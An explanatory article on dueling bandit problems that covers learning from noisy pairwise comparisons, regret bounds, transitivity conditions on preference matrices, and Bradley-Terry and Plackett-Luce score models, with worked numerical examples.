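# Dueling bandits: learning from pairwise comparisons, measuring regret, and choosing the best item or the best pair

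## Learning from pairwise comparisons

In machine learning, a dueling bandit problem involves choosing well from a fixed set of items when the only evidence comes from comparing them two at a time. In each round, a learner, normally a computer program, picks two items and observes which one wins. The comparisons are noisy, so the better item usually wins but sometimes loses. The learner has to find out which items are good, and the rounds it spends on poor items count against it. The problem is a variant of the older multi-armed bandit problem, from which it takes most of its vocabulary.

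### The ordinary bandit

"One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine. In the multi-armed version, a gambler faces K machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and must repeatedly choose which one to play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the earliest motivation to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor with several treatments for one disease must choose which to give the next patient. Websites now face the same choice when they pick an advertisement for the next visitor.

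Each machine (papers call it an arm) has a fixed probability distribution over payoffs between 0 and 1. In each round the learner chooses one arm and receives its payoff, but doesn't learn what the other arms would have paid. Regret is the average total payoff from choosing the best arm in every round, minus the sum of the average payoffs of the arms the learner chose. Suppose the best arm pays 1 coin with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 coin with probability 0.5. Each pull of the second arm adds 0.1 to the regret, so a hundred pulls add 10.

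A learner that always picks the machine with the higher average so far can do very badly. Suppose it tries each machine once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then zero, and the worse one's will always stay above zero, so the learner never tries the better machine again and its regret grows by 0.1 every round. To avoid this, the learner must explore, which means spending some rounds on arms that look inferior in case they are not. It must also exploit, which means playing the arm that looks best, because each round spent on an inferior arm adds to its regret. Most of bandit theory concerns how to divide the rounds between exploring and exploiting.

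### From payoffs to preferences

All of this assumes that each payoff is observed as a number. The dueling version came out of work on search engines, where that is often not the case. An engine can rank the documents for a query in many ways, and its operator wants the ranking method, or ranker, that serves users best. Operators conventionally pay people to judge the relevance of documents, then optimize a score based on those judgments. This is expensive and ignores who is searching and why. Clicks are free, but they are hard to convert into scores. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked the eye movements of people using a search engine and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgments. They found that clicks were informative but biased, so it is difficult to treat a click as an absolute judgment that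 a page is relevant. However, relative preferences inferred from the same clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

People are known to click on higher results more or less regardless of relevance. Interleaving, a method that Radlinski and colleagues published in 2008, avoids much of this bias by merging two rankers' results into a single list and counting which ranker's results get more clicks. The same user sees both rankers' results at once, so a preference for the top of the page should affect both about equally. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue and Joachims used interleaving to compare rankers and gave the learning problem its name. Each ranker was defined by numerical weights that could vary continuously. Their algorithm shifted the current weights slightly in a random direction, ran a duel between the old and new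 versions, and moved toward the new one if it won.

The version with a finite list of items appeared the same year, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* by Yue, Broder and colleagues (journal version 2012). The paper gives the example of a company that installs an intranet search engine for a new customer. The product has K built-in rankers, and nobody knows in advance which will suit this customer's documents, so the system has to learn this from employees' clicks while they are trying to work. The paper also mentions the taste of food and the attractiveness of products as other qualities with no natural scale. Two people asked to rate a soup from 0 to 100 may use the numbers differently, and so may one person on different days. Asking which of two soups tastes better avoids this problem.

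The drawback is that a duel yields a single win or loss. A win shows only that one item did better than the other on that occasion, and both items may be bad.

### The preference matrix

The learner has K items. In each round it picks two of them, i and j, and observes which one wins. Each duel is a Bernoulli trial in which i beats j with a fixed probability P(i,j), independently of all earlier duels. In the search setting, P(i,j) is the fraction of users who prefer the results of ranker i to those of ranker j.

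These numbers form a K × K table called the preference matrix P. One item must win each comparison, so P(i,j) = 1 − P(j,i), a property called reciprocity. (If ties are possible, a common fix is to give each item half a win, which on average is the same as choosing the winner by a fair coin toss.) By convention, P(i,i) = 1/2. That leaves K(K−1)/2 unknown numbers, one for each pair of different items.

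Take four items with P as follows, where each entry is the probability that the row item beats the column item.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Item 2 | 0.429 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Item 3 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Item 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

These numbers come from giving the items hidden scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and letting each win in proportion to its score, so item 1 beats item 2 with probability 4/(4+3), or 0.571. The learner has access to neither the scores nor the table. Item 1 is a Condorcet winner, the term in voting theory for an item that beats every other item more than half the time. Not every reciprocal matrix has one.

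Learning depends most on the gap, P(i,j) − 1/2, which is how far the probability that i beats j lies above one half. Item 1 has a gap of 0.071 over item 2, 0.167 over item 3 and 0.3 over item 4. Reversing the order of a pair changes the sign, so item 4 has a gap of −0.3 against item 1.

As in an ordinary bandit, regret measures how much worse the learner's choice was than the best one, here by how much users would have preferred the best item to the two they were shown. The learner never observes this regret, whereas in an ordinary bandit it would at least observe the reward from its choice. *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (2018), by Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a matrix of six items. If the learner compares item 2 with item 4 in the table above, its regret for that round depends on how strongly users prefer item 1 to item 2 and item 1 to item 4. The result of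 the duel gives direct information only about P(2,4).

### Estimating an entry from wins

The simplest estimate of P(i,j) is the fraction of duels between i and j that i has won. If item 1 has won 57 of 100 duels against item 2, the estimate is 0.57. Its reliability depends on the number of duels, n, and is usually measured with Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the estimate differs from the true value by c or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nc²). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for c gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval around the estimate, √(1.84/n).

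After 100 duels the half-width is 0.136. The interval for item 1 against item 2 runs from 0.434 to 0.706 and includes 1/2, so the learner cannot yet rule out that item 2 is better. If item 1 has also won 80 of 100 duels against item 4, the interval for that pair runs from 0.664 to 0.936. This lies entirely above 1/2, so the learner can conclude at this level of confidence that item 1 is better than item 4.

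The half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of duels a pair requires grows with the inverse square of its gap. Shrinking the half-width to 0.3, the gap between items 1 and 4, takes about 21 duels. Shrinking it to 0.071, the gap between items 1 and 2, takes about 362, nearly 18 times as many for a gap 4.2 times smaller. These figures are a little low, because when the half-width equals the gap, the estimate still has roughly an even chance of falling below the true value, in which case the interval still covers 1/2. To be fairly sure of telling which item is better, the learner needs a half-width of half the gap, which takes four times as many duels, or about 82 and 1,450 for the two pairs.

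A learner that checks its intervals after every duel and acts on them needs wider intervals, because each check is another chance of error. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, also warn that the share of wins can be a biased estimate, because the counts depend on the learner's earlier choices, which depended on earlier results. Yue and colleagues account for the repeated checks by requiring much higher confidence, allowing each match between two items to go wrong with probability at most 1/(TK²), where T is the horizon, the number of rounds the learner will play. With four items and 10,000 rounds, their half-width reaches 0.3 after about 133 duels and 0.071 after about 2,350. In general, a match takes on the order of log(TK) divided by the squared gap duels.

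### Few duels or cheap duels

A learner might have either of two goals. The first is to name the best item, with a stated probability of being right, after as few duels as possible. The number of duels it uses is its sample complexity, and every duel counts the same. The second is to keep regret low, in which case duels between good items add little regret and duels between bad ones add a lot. A food company running a tasting panel before a launch has the first goal, since no customer is served a bad soup during the test. The intranet search engine has the second.

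Finding the best item in few duels and keeping regret low can require quite different behavior. Yue and colleagues consider a tournament that Feige and colleagues designed in 1994, which finds the best of K items with close to the fewest possible duels by running small contests and promoting the winners. Suppose one of these contests has three poor items that are almost equal. The tournament has to separate them, which may take an enormous number of duels, and in each one nearly all users would have preferred the best item to either of the two shown. A low-regret learner doesn't need to know how the poor items rank. In the four-item example, separating item 2 from item 3 takes about 184 duels at the 95% level, none of which include item 1. Separating item 3 from item 1 takes only about 66 duels at the same level, and item 3 can then be dropped, however it compares with item 2.

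A looser definition of sample complexity lets the learner return any item that the best one beats by less than a tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1, item 2 would be acceptable, and the learner could skip the longest match in the table.

The two aims are still related. A learner that has found the best item can stop exploring and play that item against itself for the remaining rounds. These duels provide no new information, but under the usual definitions they add no regret. Since no single round can add more than 1 to the regret, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, the regret from finding the best item is at most the number of duels it took to find it.

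### How regret grows with the horizon

A learner that settles on the wrong item adds to its regret in every remaining round, so its total regret grows in proportion to T. Regret grows much more slowly for good algorithms, and most of their guarantees are either logarithmic or square-root in T.

The regret grows with log T because the learner needs more confidence in its choice when the game is longer. If it commits to the wrong item for the rest of the game, it can incur regret of up to T. Keeping the probability of a mistake to 1/T limits the expected regret from mistakes to at most 1, however long the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes a number of duels proportional to log T divided by the squared gap. If each of these duels adds regret about equal to the gap, the regret of the match is about log T divided by the gap. For K items and matrices that follow a consistent ranking, Yue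 and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, (K/gap)·log T, where the gap is between the two best items. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Lai and Robbins proved the corresponding lower bound for the ordinary bandit in 1985.

The bound has the gap in its denominator, so it becomes useless as the gap approaches zero. But a tiny gap can't cause much regret, because the two items are nearly equal. Suppose T = 10,000 and the gap is 0.01. Separating the two items at the 95% level would take over 18,000 duels, more than the learner has. If it shows the worse item in every round, its regret is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100. With a gap of 0.001 the regret would be at most 10, and a gap of 0.1 is wide enough to detect early. The worst case lies in between, at gaps of around 1/√T, where the regret is around √T. For ordinary bandits with K arms, Bubeck and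 Cesa-Bianchi give the worst case as √(TK), up to a constant, and describe an algorithm that attains it.

The same algorithm can have both a logarithmic and a square-root guarantee because the logarithmic one fixes the matrix as the horizon grows, while the square-root one holds for the worst matrix at each horizon. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises log T by half, from 9.2 to 13.8, but multiplies √T by ten. Yue and Joachims, whose learner searched a continuum of rankers, could guarantee only T^(3/4) growth, a factor of about 32 over the same range. This is still slower than the growth of T itself, so the regret per round falls toward zero.

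## Which preference matrices have a best item

Regret compares the learner's choices with a best item, but a preference matrix need not have one. The matrix's only constraint so far is reciprocity, so each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs can have any winning probability. With three items, item 1 might usually beat item 2, item 2 usually beat item 3, and item 3 usually beat item 1. This can happen even if every user ranks the items consistently. If a third of users rank them 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2, then two thirds of users prefer item 1 to item 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

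Most work on dueling bandits therefore assumes some structure in the matrix. A stronger assumption lets the learner infer more from each duel, but fewer real matrices satisfy it.

### One winner and no ranking

The weakest assumption in common use is that the matrix has a Condorcet winner. This constrains only the winner's own duels, where its gap over every other item must be positive. There can't be two such items, since each would have to beat the other. The remaining items can relate to one another in any way, as in this matrix from Chen and Frazier's *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (2017):

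| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Item 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Item 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Item 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Chen and Frazier added an extra test using a matrix in which item 1 wins 60% of its duels against each of the others. Item 2 beats item 3, item 3 beats item 4, and item 4 beats item 2, so the matrix has a best item but no second-best. They note that experiments in the field commonly use matrices with a full ranking, even when the algorithm's theory covers more general ones.

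### A ranking of all the items

A total ordering rules out such cycles, because the items can be numbered from 1 to K so that P(i,j) is at least 1/2 whenever i comes before j. Saha and Gaillard (2021), in *Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Sleeping*, assume a total ordering because some of their items may be unavailable in any given round, as when a restaurant is closed, and there must be a best item among those left. In the matrix above, there would be no best item if item 1 were unavailable.

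An item is best in a subset if it beats or ties with every other item in the subset. A total ordering exists exactly when every subset has a best item. Given a total ordering, the highest-ranked item in any subset is best. Conversely, if every subset has a best item, we can list the best of all K items first, then the best of the remaining items, and so on. Each item in this list beats or ties with everything after it, so the list is a total ordering.

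*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on models of random choice, defines a closely related condition on any three items, called weak stochastic transitivity: if i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. When no two items tie, this condition is equivalent to a total ordering.

A total ordering fixes which item of each pair is better but says nothing about by how much. The following matrix has one:

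| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Item 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Item 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Item 1 is the best of the three, yet item 2 beats item 3 more often than item 1 does. This could happen if item 3 were a poor copy of item 2 and item 1 were quite different from both. Nearly everyone would prefer item 2 to its copy, but more people would disagree about items 1 and 3, depending on their tastes.

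### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity excludes this case. It requires a total ordering in which, if i ranks above j and j above k, then P(i,k) is at least as large as both P(i,j) and P(j,k). The three-item matrix violates this condition because P(1,3) is 0.7 and would have to be at least 0.9. The example with scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 satisfies it.

Moderate stochastic transitivity is an intermediate condition that roughly requires P(i,k) to be at least the smaller of P(i,j) and P(j,k). The three-item matrix meets it because P(1,3) is 0.7, which is more than 0.6. If P(1,3) were lowered to 0.55, the matrix would no longer meet the condition, but the items would still have a total ordering.

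*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that under strong transitivity, the best achievable error in estimating the whole matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K as the number of items, K, grows. Under the moderate and weak versions, no meaningful estimate of the whole matrix is possible. With only a total ordering, for instance, each entry above the diagonal can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1 regardless of the other entries, so duels between one pair give no information about the size of another pair's gap.

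*One Arrow, Two Kills* (Gaillard, Saha and Dan, 2022) also calls its assumption a total ordering, but defines it as a ranking in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. If the items in a table are listed in this order, the numbers in each column never increase from top to bottom. The third column of the three-item matrix is 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, so the matrix fails this test as well.

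This row condition is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. To show that strong transitivity implies it, let i rank above j, and compare their probabilities of beating a third item k.

- If k ranks below both, strong transitivity applied to i, j and k gives P(i,k) ≥ P(j,k) directly.
- If k ranks between them, then i beats or ties with k, and k beats or ties with j. So P(i,k) ≥ 1/2 ≥ P(j,k).
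- If k ranks above both, strong transitivity applied to k, i and j gives P(k,j) ≥ P(k,i). Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality, so P(i,k) ≥ P(j,k).

When the opponent is i or j, the condition reduces to i beating or tying with j. For the converse, suppose the row condition holds and i ranks above j and j above k. Item i does at least as well against j as j does against itself, so P(i,j) ≥ 1/2 and the ranking is a total ordering. Item i also does at least as well as j against k, so P(i,k) ≥ P(j,k). Item j does at least as well as k against i, so P(j,i) ≥ P(k,i), and by reciprocity P(i,k) ≥ P(i,j). Strong transitivity requires these last two inequalities.

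The total ordering in Saha and Gaillard is therefore a weaker assumption than the one in Gaillard and colleagues, although both papers use the same name. The difference matters when a learner needs an item's strongest opponent. Under the row condition, item 1 is the strongest opponent of every lower item. Under a total ordering alone, the strongest opponent may be a different item. In the three-item matrix, for example, item 3's strongest opponent is item 2.

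### The stochastic triangle inequality

Strong transitivity sets a minimum for the gap between distant items, and the stochastic triangle inequality sets a maximum. If i ranks above j and j above k, the gap of i over k is at most the gap of i over j plus the gap of j over k. For example, if P(1,2) = P(2,3) = 0.6 and P(1,3) = 0.9, strong transitivity holds but the triangle inequality fails, because the gap of item 1 over item 3 is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

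The triangle inequality does not imply strong transitivity either. The matrix with the poor copy has gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. It satisfies the triangle inequality because 0.2 is less than 0.1 + 0.4, but it violates strong transitivity because 0.2 is less than 0.4. The strongest assumption on this list is therefore that both conditions hold, which Yue and colleagues assumed for their first algorithm.

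*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives utility-based models as an example that satisfies both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. In these models, P(i,j) is an increasing function of the difference between two hidden scores. That is enough for strong transitivity, but the triangle inequality needs a further condition on the function. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, with a function that turns a difference of 1 into 0.6 and a difference of 2 into 0.9, produce the matrix that violates it. The inequality holds if the function levels off as the difference grows, as it does in the Plackett-Luce model behind the four-item example.

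### What the assumptions buy

Even if the learner assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, it can discard any item that loses a match, because the winner beats every other item. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses this fact to run a knockout tournament. If every pair of items has a gap of at least Δ, the method finds the winner with probability 1 − δ in an average of (K/Δ²)·(log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)) duels, up to a constant factor. Only matches involving the winner need the correct result, so cycles among the other items don't matter. Every gap must be positive, though, because a match between two tied items could go on forever. A variant of the method drops this requirement if the learner knows a lower bound on the winner's gaps.

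A ranking helps some algorithms more than others. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, keeps the winner of each match on to face the next challenger. With a total ordering, the expected number of rounds in which neither item shown is the best one is at most of order K log K, however many rounds are played. With only a Condorcet winner, their bound is of order K². In a ranking, each better challenger that takes over is higher than the item it replaces, and there are only K places. If the items form three groups that beat one another in a cycle, there may always be another better challenger, and the number of matches against better challengers grows with K instead of log K. Wang and Ding later obtained a bound linear in K without a ranking, for a fixed positive Δ, so cycles don't make K² growth unavoidable.

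Under strong transitivity, each inferior item loses by the widest margin to item 1, so the quickest way to rule an item out is to compare it with the best one, or with the best candidate so far. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a later algorithm by Yue and Joachims, Beat the Mean, that relaxes strong transitivity by a factor γ, so that γ times the gap of i over k must be at least as large as the other two gaps. Its regret bound grows as γ⁷. The matrix with the poor copy has γ = 2, since item 1's gap of 0.2 over item 3 is half of item 2's gap of 0.4, and this makes the bound 128 times as large. The regret in practice may rise by much less.

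The triangle inequality keeps small errors from adding up to a large one. Suppose the learner would accept any item that the best one beats by a gap of at most 0.1, and it holds a tournament in which item 2 knocks out item 1 and then item 3 knocks out item 2. If the gaps are 0.1, each result looks harmless. But in the matrix with P(1,3) = 0.9, item 3 loses to item 1 nine times out of ten. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, assume both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, and find an item within a tolerance ε of the best in about K/ε² duels at a fixed confidence. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the same group then showed that strong transitivity alone is enough for a number of duels linear in K. Ranking all the items approximately takes a number of duels that grows only a little faster than K log K if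 the triangle inequality holds, but without it no algorithm can do better than order K².

Kleine Buening and Saha use the triangle inequality for preferences that change over time. The current best item may be unknown, but the learner can compare a poor item with a decent stand-in. If the stand-in is close to the best and the poor item is close to the stand-in, the poor item can't be far from the best. Their general regret bound grows with the number of times the Condorcet winner changes. Under strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, the bound grows only with the number of changes large enough to cause substantial regret.

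### Finding the winner from other items' defeats

Duels between inferior items can be very informative even when there is no ranking. Suppose we change the numbers in Chen and Frazier's matrix so that item 1 beats each of the others only 51% of the time, while items 2, 3 and 4 beat one another in the same cycle 90% of the time. By the rough 95% calculation used earlier, it takes about 18,400 duels to establish that item 1 beats any one of the others, or about 55,000 for all three. It takes only about 12 duels each to establish that item 2 beats item 3, item 3 beats item 4, and item 4 beats item 2. After those 36 duels, items 2, 3 and 4 have each lost to another item, so if the matrix has a Condorcet winner, it must be item 1, which hasn't yet taken part in a duel. If the matrix has no Condorcet winner, the same reasoning could lead us to pick an item that loses to every other.

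Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, turn this idea into an algorithm that needs only a Condorcet winner. Their starting point is the cost of the direct route, in which every item has to lose to the winner:

H_direct = log(1/δ) × the sum, over all other items i, of 1/(the winner's gap over i)².

A 2024 method by Maiti and colleagues achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Under strong transitivity it is also the best possible, because no other opponent beats an item by more than the winner does. In the cyclic example it uses more comparisons than necessary, as does any method whose number of comparisons depends on the smallest gap in the matrix, such as Wang and Ding's.

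The alternative is to find, for each inferior item, an opponent that clearly beats it. These opponents aren't known in advance, so the learner has to search for one and then verify the defeat. Let g(i,s) be the size of item i's s-th largest losing gap, so s opponents beat it by at least that much. A randomly chosen opponent is one of these with probability about s/K, so the learner has to try about K/s opponents, with about 1/g(i,s)² duels each. The search therefore takes about K/(s·g(i,s)²) duels. Verifying the defeat with confidence 1 − δ takes about log(1/δ)/g(i,s)² more.

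Suppose there are 100 items, and a certain item loses to five opponents by a gap of 0.4 and to another fifty by 0.2. Leaving out constants, finding one of the five takes about 125 duels, and verifying the defeat takes 6.25·log(1/δ). Accepting any of the 55 reduces the search to about 45 duels but raises the verification to 25·log(1/δ). With δ = 0.1, accepting any of the 55 takes fewer duels in total, about 103 against 139. With δ = 0.001, looking for one of the five takes fewer, about 168 against 218. The more certain the learner has to be, the more useful it is to search for strong opponents.

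Saad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm needs no more duels than whichever of the two routes needs fewer, up to logarithmic factors. The second route needs the total number of search and verification duels over all inferior items, with the best choice of s for each, plus log(1/δ) times the largest number of search duels for any single item. This last term accounts for the risk of an unlucky search.

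The algorithm starts with a guess at the number of duels it will need and doubles the guess whenever it fails to reach a verified answer. Within each attempt, it goes through a series of rounds, gives every remaining item a score, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. It computes an item's score in three steps:

1. It spends a quarter of the item's share of duels searching for a strong opponent. The search covers all K items, including those it has already dropped, because a dropped item may still be the one that beats this one most clearly.
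2. It spends another quarter on new duels against the opponent it found, to estimate the gap. A negative estimate lowers the score, and a positive one counts as zero.
3. It spends the remaining half estimating how the item does against its tougher opponents among those still in play. It looks for a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of the item's gaps, and adds this to the score.

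The third step protects a winner that is nearly tied with one opponent. The first two steps would give it a score close to zero, much like a mediocre item's, even though most of its other gaps may be well above zero. Reciprocity guarantees that at least a quarter of the remaining items fail to beat at least a quarter of the field, so there are always enough low scores to fill the bottom eighth.

An attempt ends with one item left, which the algorithm can try to verify in two ways. It can check that every group it dropped had scores clearly below zero, which the Condorcet winner's score would not be, or it can test directly that the last item beats each of the others. Either check is enough, so there is no need to know which one takes fewer comparisons or what value of s to aim for.

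The paper's lower bounds show that the comparisons used in the search are unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. For any matrix with a Condorcet winner and no ties, Saad and colleagues can rearrange the gaps so that each inferior item loses by the same set of margins, but with those margins reassigned among the opponents that beat it. On some such arrangement, any reliable algorithm needs about as many comparisons as the search uses. The rearrangement never changes which item of a pair is better, so the bound holds even for a learner that may assume a total ordering.

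A total ordering also limits how much the second route can save. The second-ranked item loses only to the first, so the learner can rule it out only by comparing it with the first. If that item is the winner's closest rival, the second route's bound is no better than the direct route's. The savings come when the closest rival ranks lower and loses heavily to another item, or when there is no ranking.

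Karnin's earlier method, from 2016, also searches for each item's strongest opponent, but its guarantee includes a number of search duels that grows at least as fast as K². For a fixed δ and many items, the bound in Saad and colleagues is never larger than Karnin's and can be smaller by a factor of up to K. As δ approaches zero with the matrix fixed, Karnin's bound can be smaller. However, Karnin's bound limits the average number of duels, while the newer one limits the number in all but a fraction δ of runs.

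Simulations support this. With 64 items and δ = 0.1, the new algorithm used fewer duels than Maiti and colleagues' method over a range of gaps between the inferior items. Karnin's method became competitive when those gaps were large, but in tests with 100 to 900 items, the number of duels it used rose much faster than the new algorithm's. Saad and colleagues scaled each method by a fixed factor to offset overcautious theoretical constants, so the growth rates are more informative than the exact counts. Their guarantee omits a logarithm raised to the sixth power, and the algorithm needs a budget of at least about 330 duels to return an answer, even for four items. For a problem as small as the cyclic example, comparing every pair would be quicker.

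## Hidden scores and the Plackett-Luce model

A preference matrix for 100 items has 4,950 free entries, one for each pair. If each item has a hidden score and the scores determine every winning probability, the learner has to estimate at most 100 numbers, and a duel between two items also helps predict duels between others.

### Link functions and random utility

A utility-based model gives each item i a numerical utility u(i) and sets P(i,j) = σ(u(i) − u(j)). The link function σ turns a difference in utility into a probability. It increases with the difference, equals 1/2 when the difference is zero, and satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), which makes the matrix reciprocal. Yue and Joachims used the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe a linear link from Ailon and colleagues, in which utilities lie between 0 and 1 and P(i,j) = (1 + u(i) − u(j))/2. With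 the linear link, each gap is half the difference in utility, so the gap of item 1 over item 3 is exactly the gap of 1 over 2 plus the gap of 2 over 3.

Any increasing link σ gives strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose u(i) ≥ u(j) ≥ u(k). Then u(i) − u(k) is the sum of two nonnegative differences, u(i) − u(j) and u(j) − u(k), so it is at least as large as either one. Since σ is increasing, P(i,k) is at least as large as both P(i,j) and P(j,k).

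The reverse is not true, because some matrices with strong transitivity cannot come from utilities. Let P(1,2) = 0.7, P(2,3) = P(3,4) = 0.6, P(1,3) = 0.75, P(2,4) = 0.8 and P(1,4) = 0.9. If these came from utilities, item 1 would lead item 2 by more than item 3 leads item 4, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. If we add item 2's lead over item 3 to both sides, item 1 would lead item 3 by more than item 2 leads item 4. P(1,3) would then be larger than P(2,4), but it is 0.75 and P(2,4) is 0.8.

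Random utility models explain the noise in a duel. Each time a user compares items, each item's appeal is its utility plus a fresh random error, and the user picks the item with the most appeal. The distribution of the errors determines the link. Normal errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, give exactly the logistic link.

### Bradley-Terry: odds that multiply

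If the link is logistic and we write θ(i) for e^(u(i)), the formula becomes

P(i,j) = θ(i) / (θ(i) + θ(j)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, although Zermelo introduced it in 1929. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the four-item example are values of θ, and "score" means θ from here on.

The odds of i over j are P(i,j)/P(j,i), which in this model equals θ(i)/θ(j). Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If item 1 has odds of 4/3 over item 2, and item 2 has odds of 3/2 over item 3, then item 1 has odds of 4/3 × 3/2 = 2 over item 3. The learner can therefore work out that P(1,3) = 2/3 without a duel between items 1 and 3.

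The indirect estimate is less precise than a direct one because it combines the errors of two comparisons. Suppose item 1 wins 57 of 100 duels against item 2, and item 2 wins 60 of 100 against item 3. The estimated odds of item 1 over item 3 are 1.33 × 1.5, or 1.99, and the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval for P(1,3) of 0.53 to 0.78. If item 1 had won 67 of 100 direct duels against item 3, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.75, even though that is half as many duels.

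Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the win probabilities unchanged, since 40/(40+30) is the same as 4/(4+3). Only the ratios between scores can be learned from duels, which is why Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count K − 1 free parameters for K items. Adding the same constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged. To pick one set of numbers, users often make the scores sum to 1 or the utilities sum to 0. The scores don't measure how good the items are in absolute terms.

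Raising every score to the same power does change the matrix. Squaring the scores gives 16, 9, 4 and 1, which keeps the ranking but increases P(1,2) from 0.571 to 0.64.

### Plackett-Luce: subsets and rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same rule to more than two items. In a set S of items, item i wins with probability θ(i) divided by the sum of the scores in S. Item 1 wins against all three others with probability 4/10, or 4/7 if item 2 is missing.

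A full ranking comes from repeating this choice without replacement. The user picks a winner from all the items, then another from those left, and so on. The probability of the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 is

4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133,

and the probability of the exact reverse is 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7, or about 0.01. The most probable ranking always lists the items in order of score, though in this example it comes up less than one time in seven.

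Item i ranks above item j in a random Plackett-Luce ranking with the Bradley-Terry probability, because at the stage when the user first picks one of the two, their chances are in the ratio θ(i) to θ(j), whatever other items remain. A duel between i and j therefore has the same probabilities as drawing a random ranking and checking which of the two is higher.

### Estimating the scores

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. The likelihood is the product, over all ordered pairs, of P(i,j) raised to the power w(i,j), where w(i,j) is the number of times item i has beaten item j. At the maximum, each item's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts.

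Suppose each pair of items 1, 2 and 3 has dueled 100 times, with 57 wins for item 1 over item 2, 60 for item 2 over item 3, and 70 for item 1 over item 3. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, because the first two imply odds of 1.99 for item 1 over item 3, while the direct duels give 2.33. The maximum-likelihood scores are about 2.20, 1.58 and 1. They predict 58.2 wins for item 1 over item 2 and 68.8 over item 3, which add up to the 127 duels item 1 actually won.

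Zermelo's algorithm finds these scores by repeating one update. An item's new score is its total number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of duels between the two items divided by the total of their current scores. If all scores start at 1, the first update gives item 1 a score of 127/(100/2 + 100/2), or 1.27, and gives items 2 and 3 scores of 1.03 and 0.70. According to Fang and colleagues, a rearrangement of the update that Newman published in 2023 usually converges much faster, provided it updates the scores one at a time.

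The likelihood doesn't always have a maximum. If an item has won every duel so far, the likelihood keeps rising as that item's score goes to infinity. Ford proved in 1957 that there is a unique finite solution exactly when, however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. When a learner has just started, its data will often fail this condition. The learner can add a few fictitious wins and losses, or use a prior distribution that keeps the scores finite.

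### Finding the best item by sorting

Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2015), in *Online Rank Elicitation for Plackett-Luce*, use the model to learn more from each duel. Their learner must find an item within a tolerance ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. It chooses its duels with QuickSort, a standard sorting method that picks a random item as the pivot, compares every other item with it, puts the winners above it and the losers below, and then sorts each group the same way.

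To find the best item, the learner needs only the first step of the sort, which takes one duel fewer than the number of items left. Suppose the pivot, item 2, loses to item 1 and beats items 3 and 4. The learner records these three results and two that follow from them, that item 1 is above item 3 and above item 4. It repeats this with new random pivots and keeps a tally for each pair. It drops an item when the confidence interval for that item's chance of beating another lies entirely below 1/2. It stops when some item's intervals against all the other remaining items lie above 1/2 − ε.

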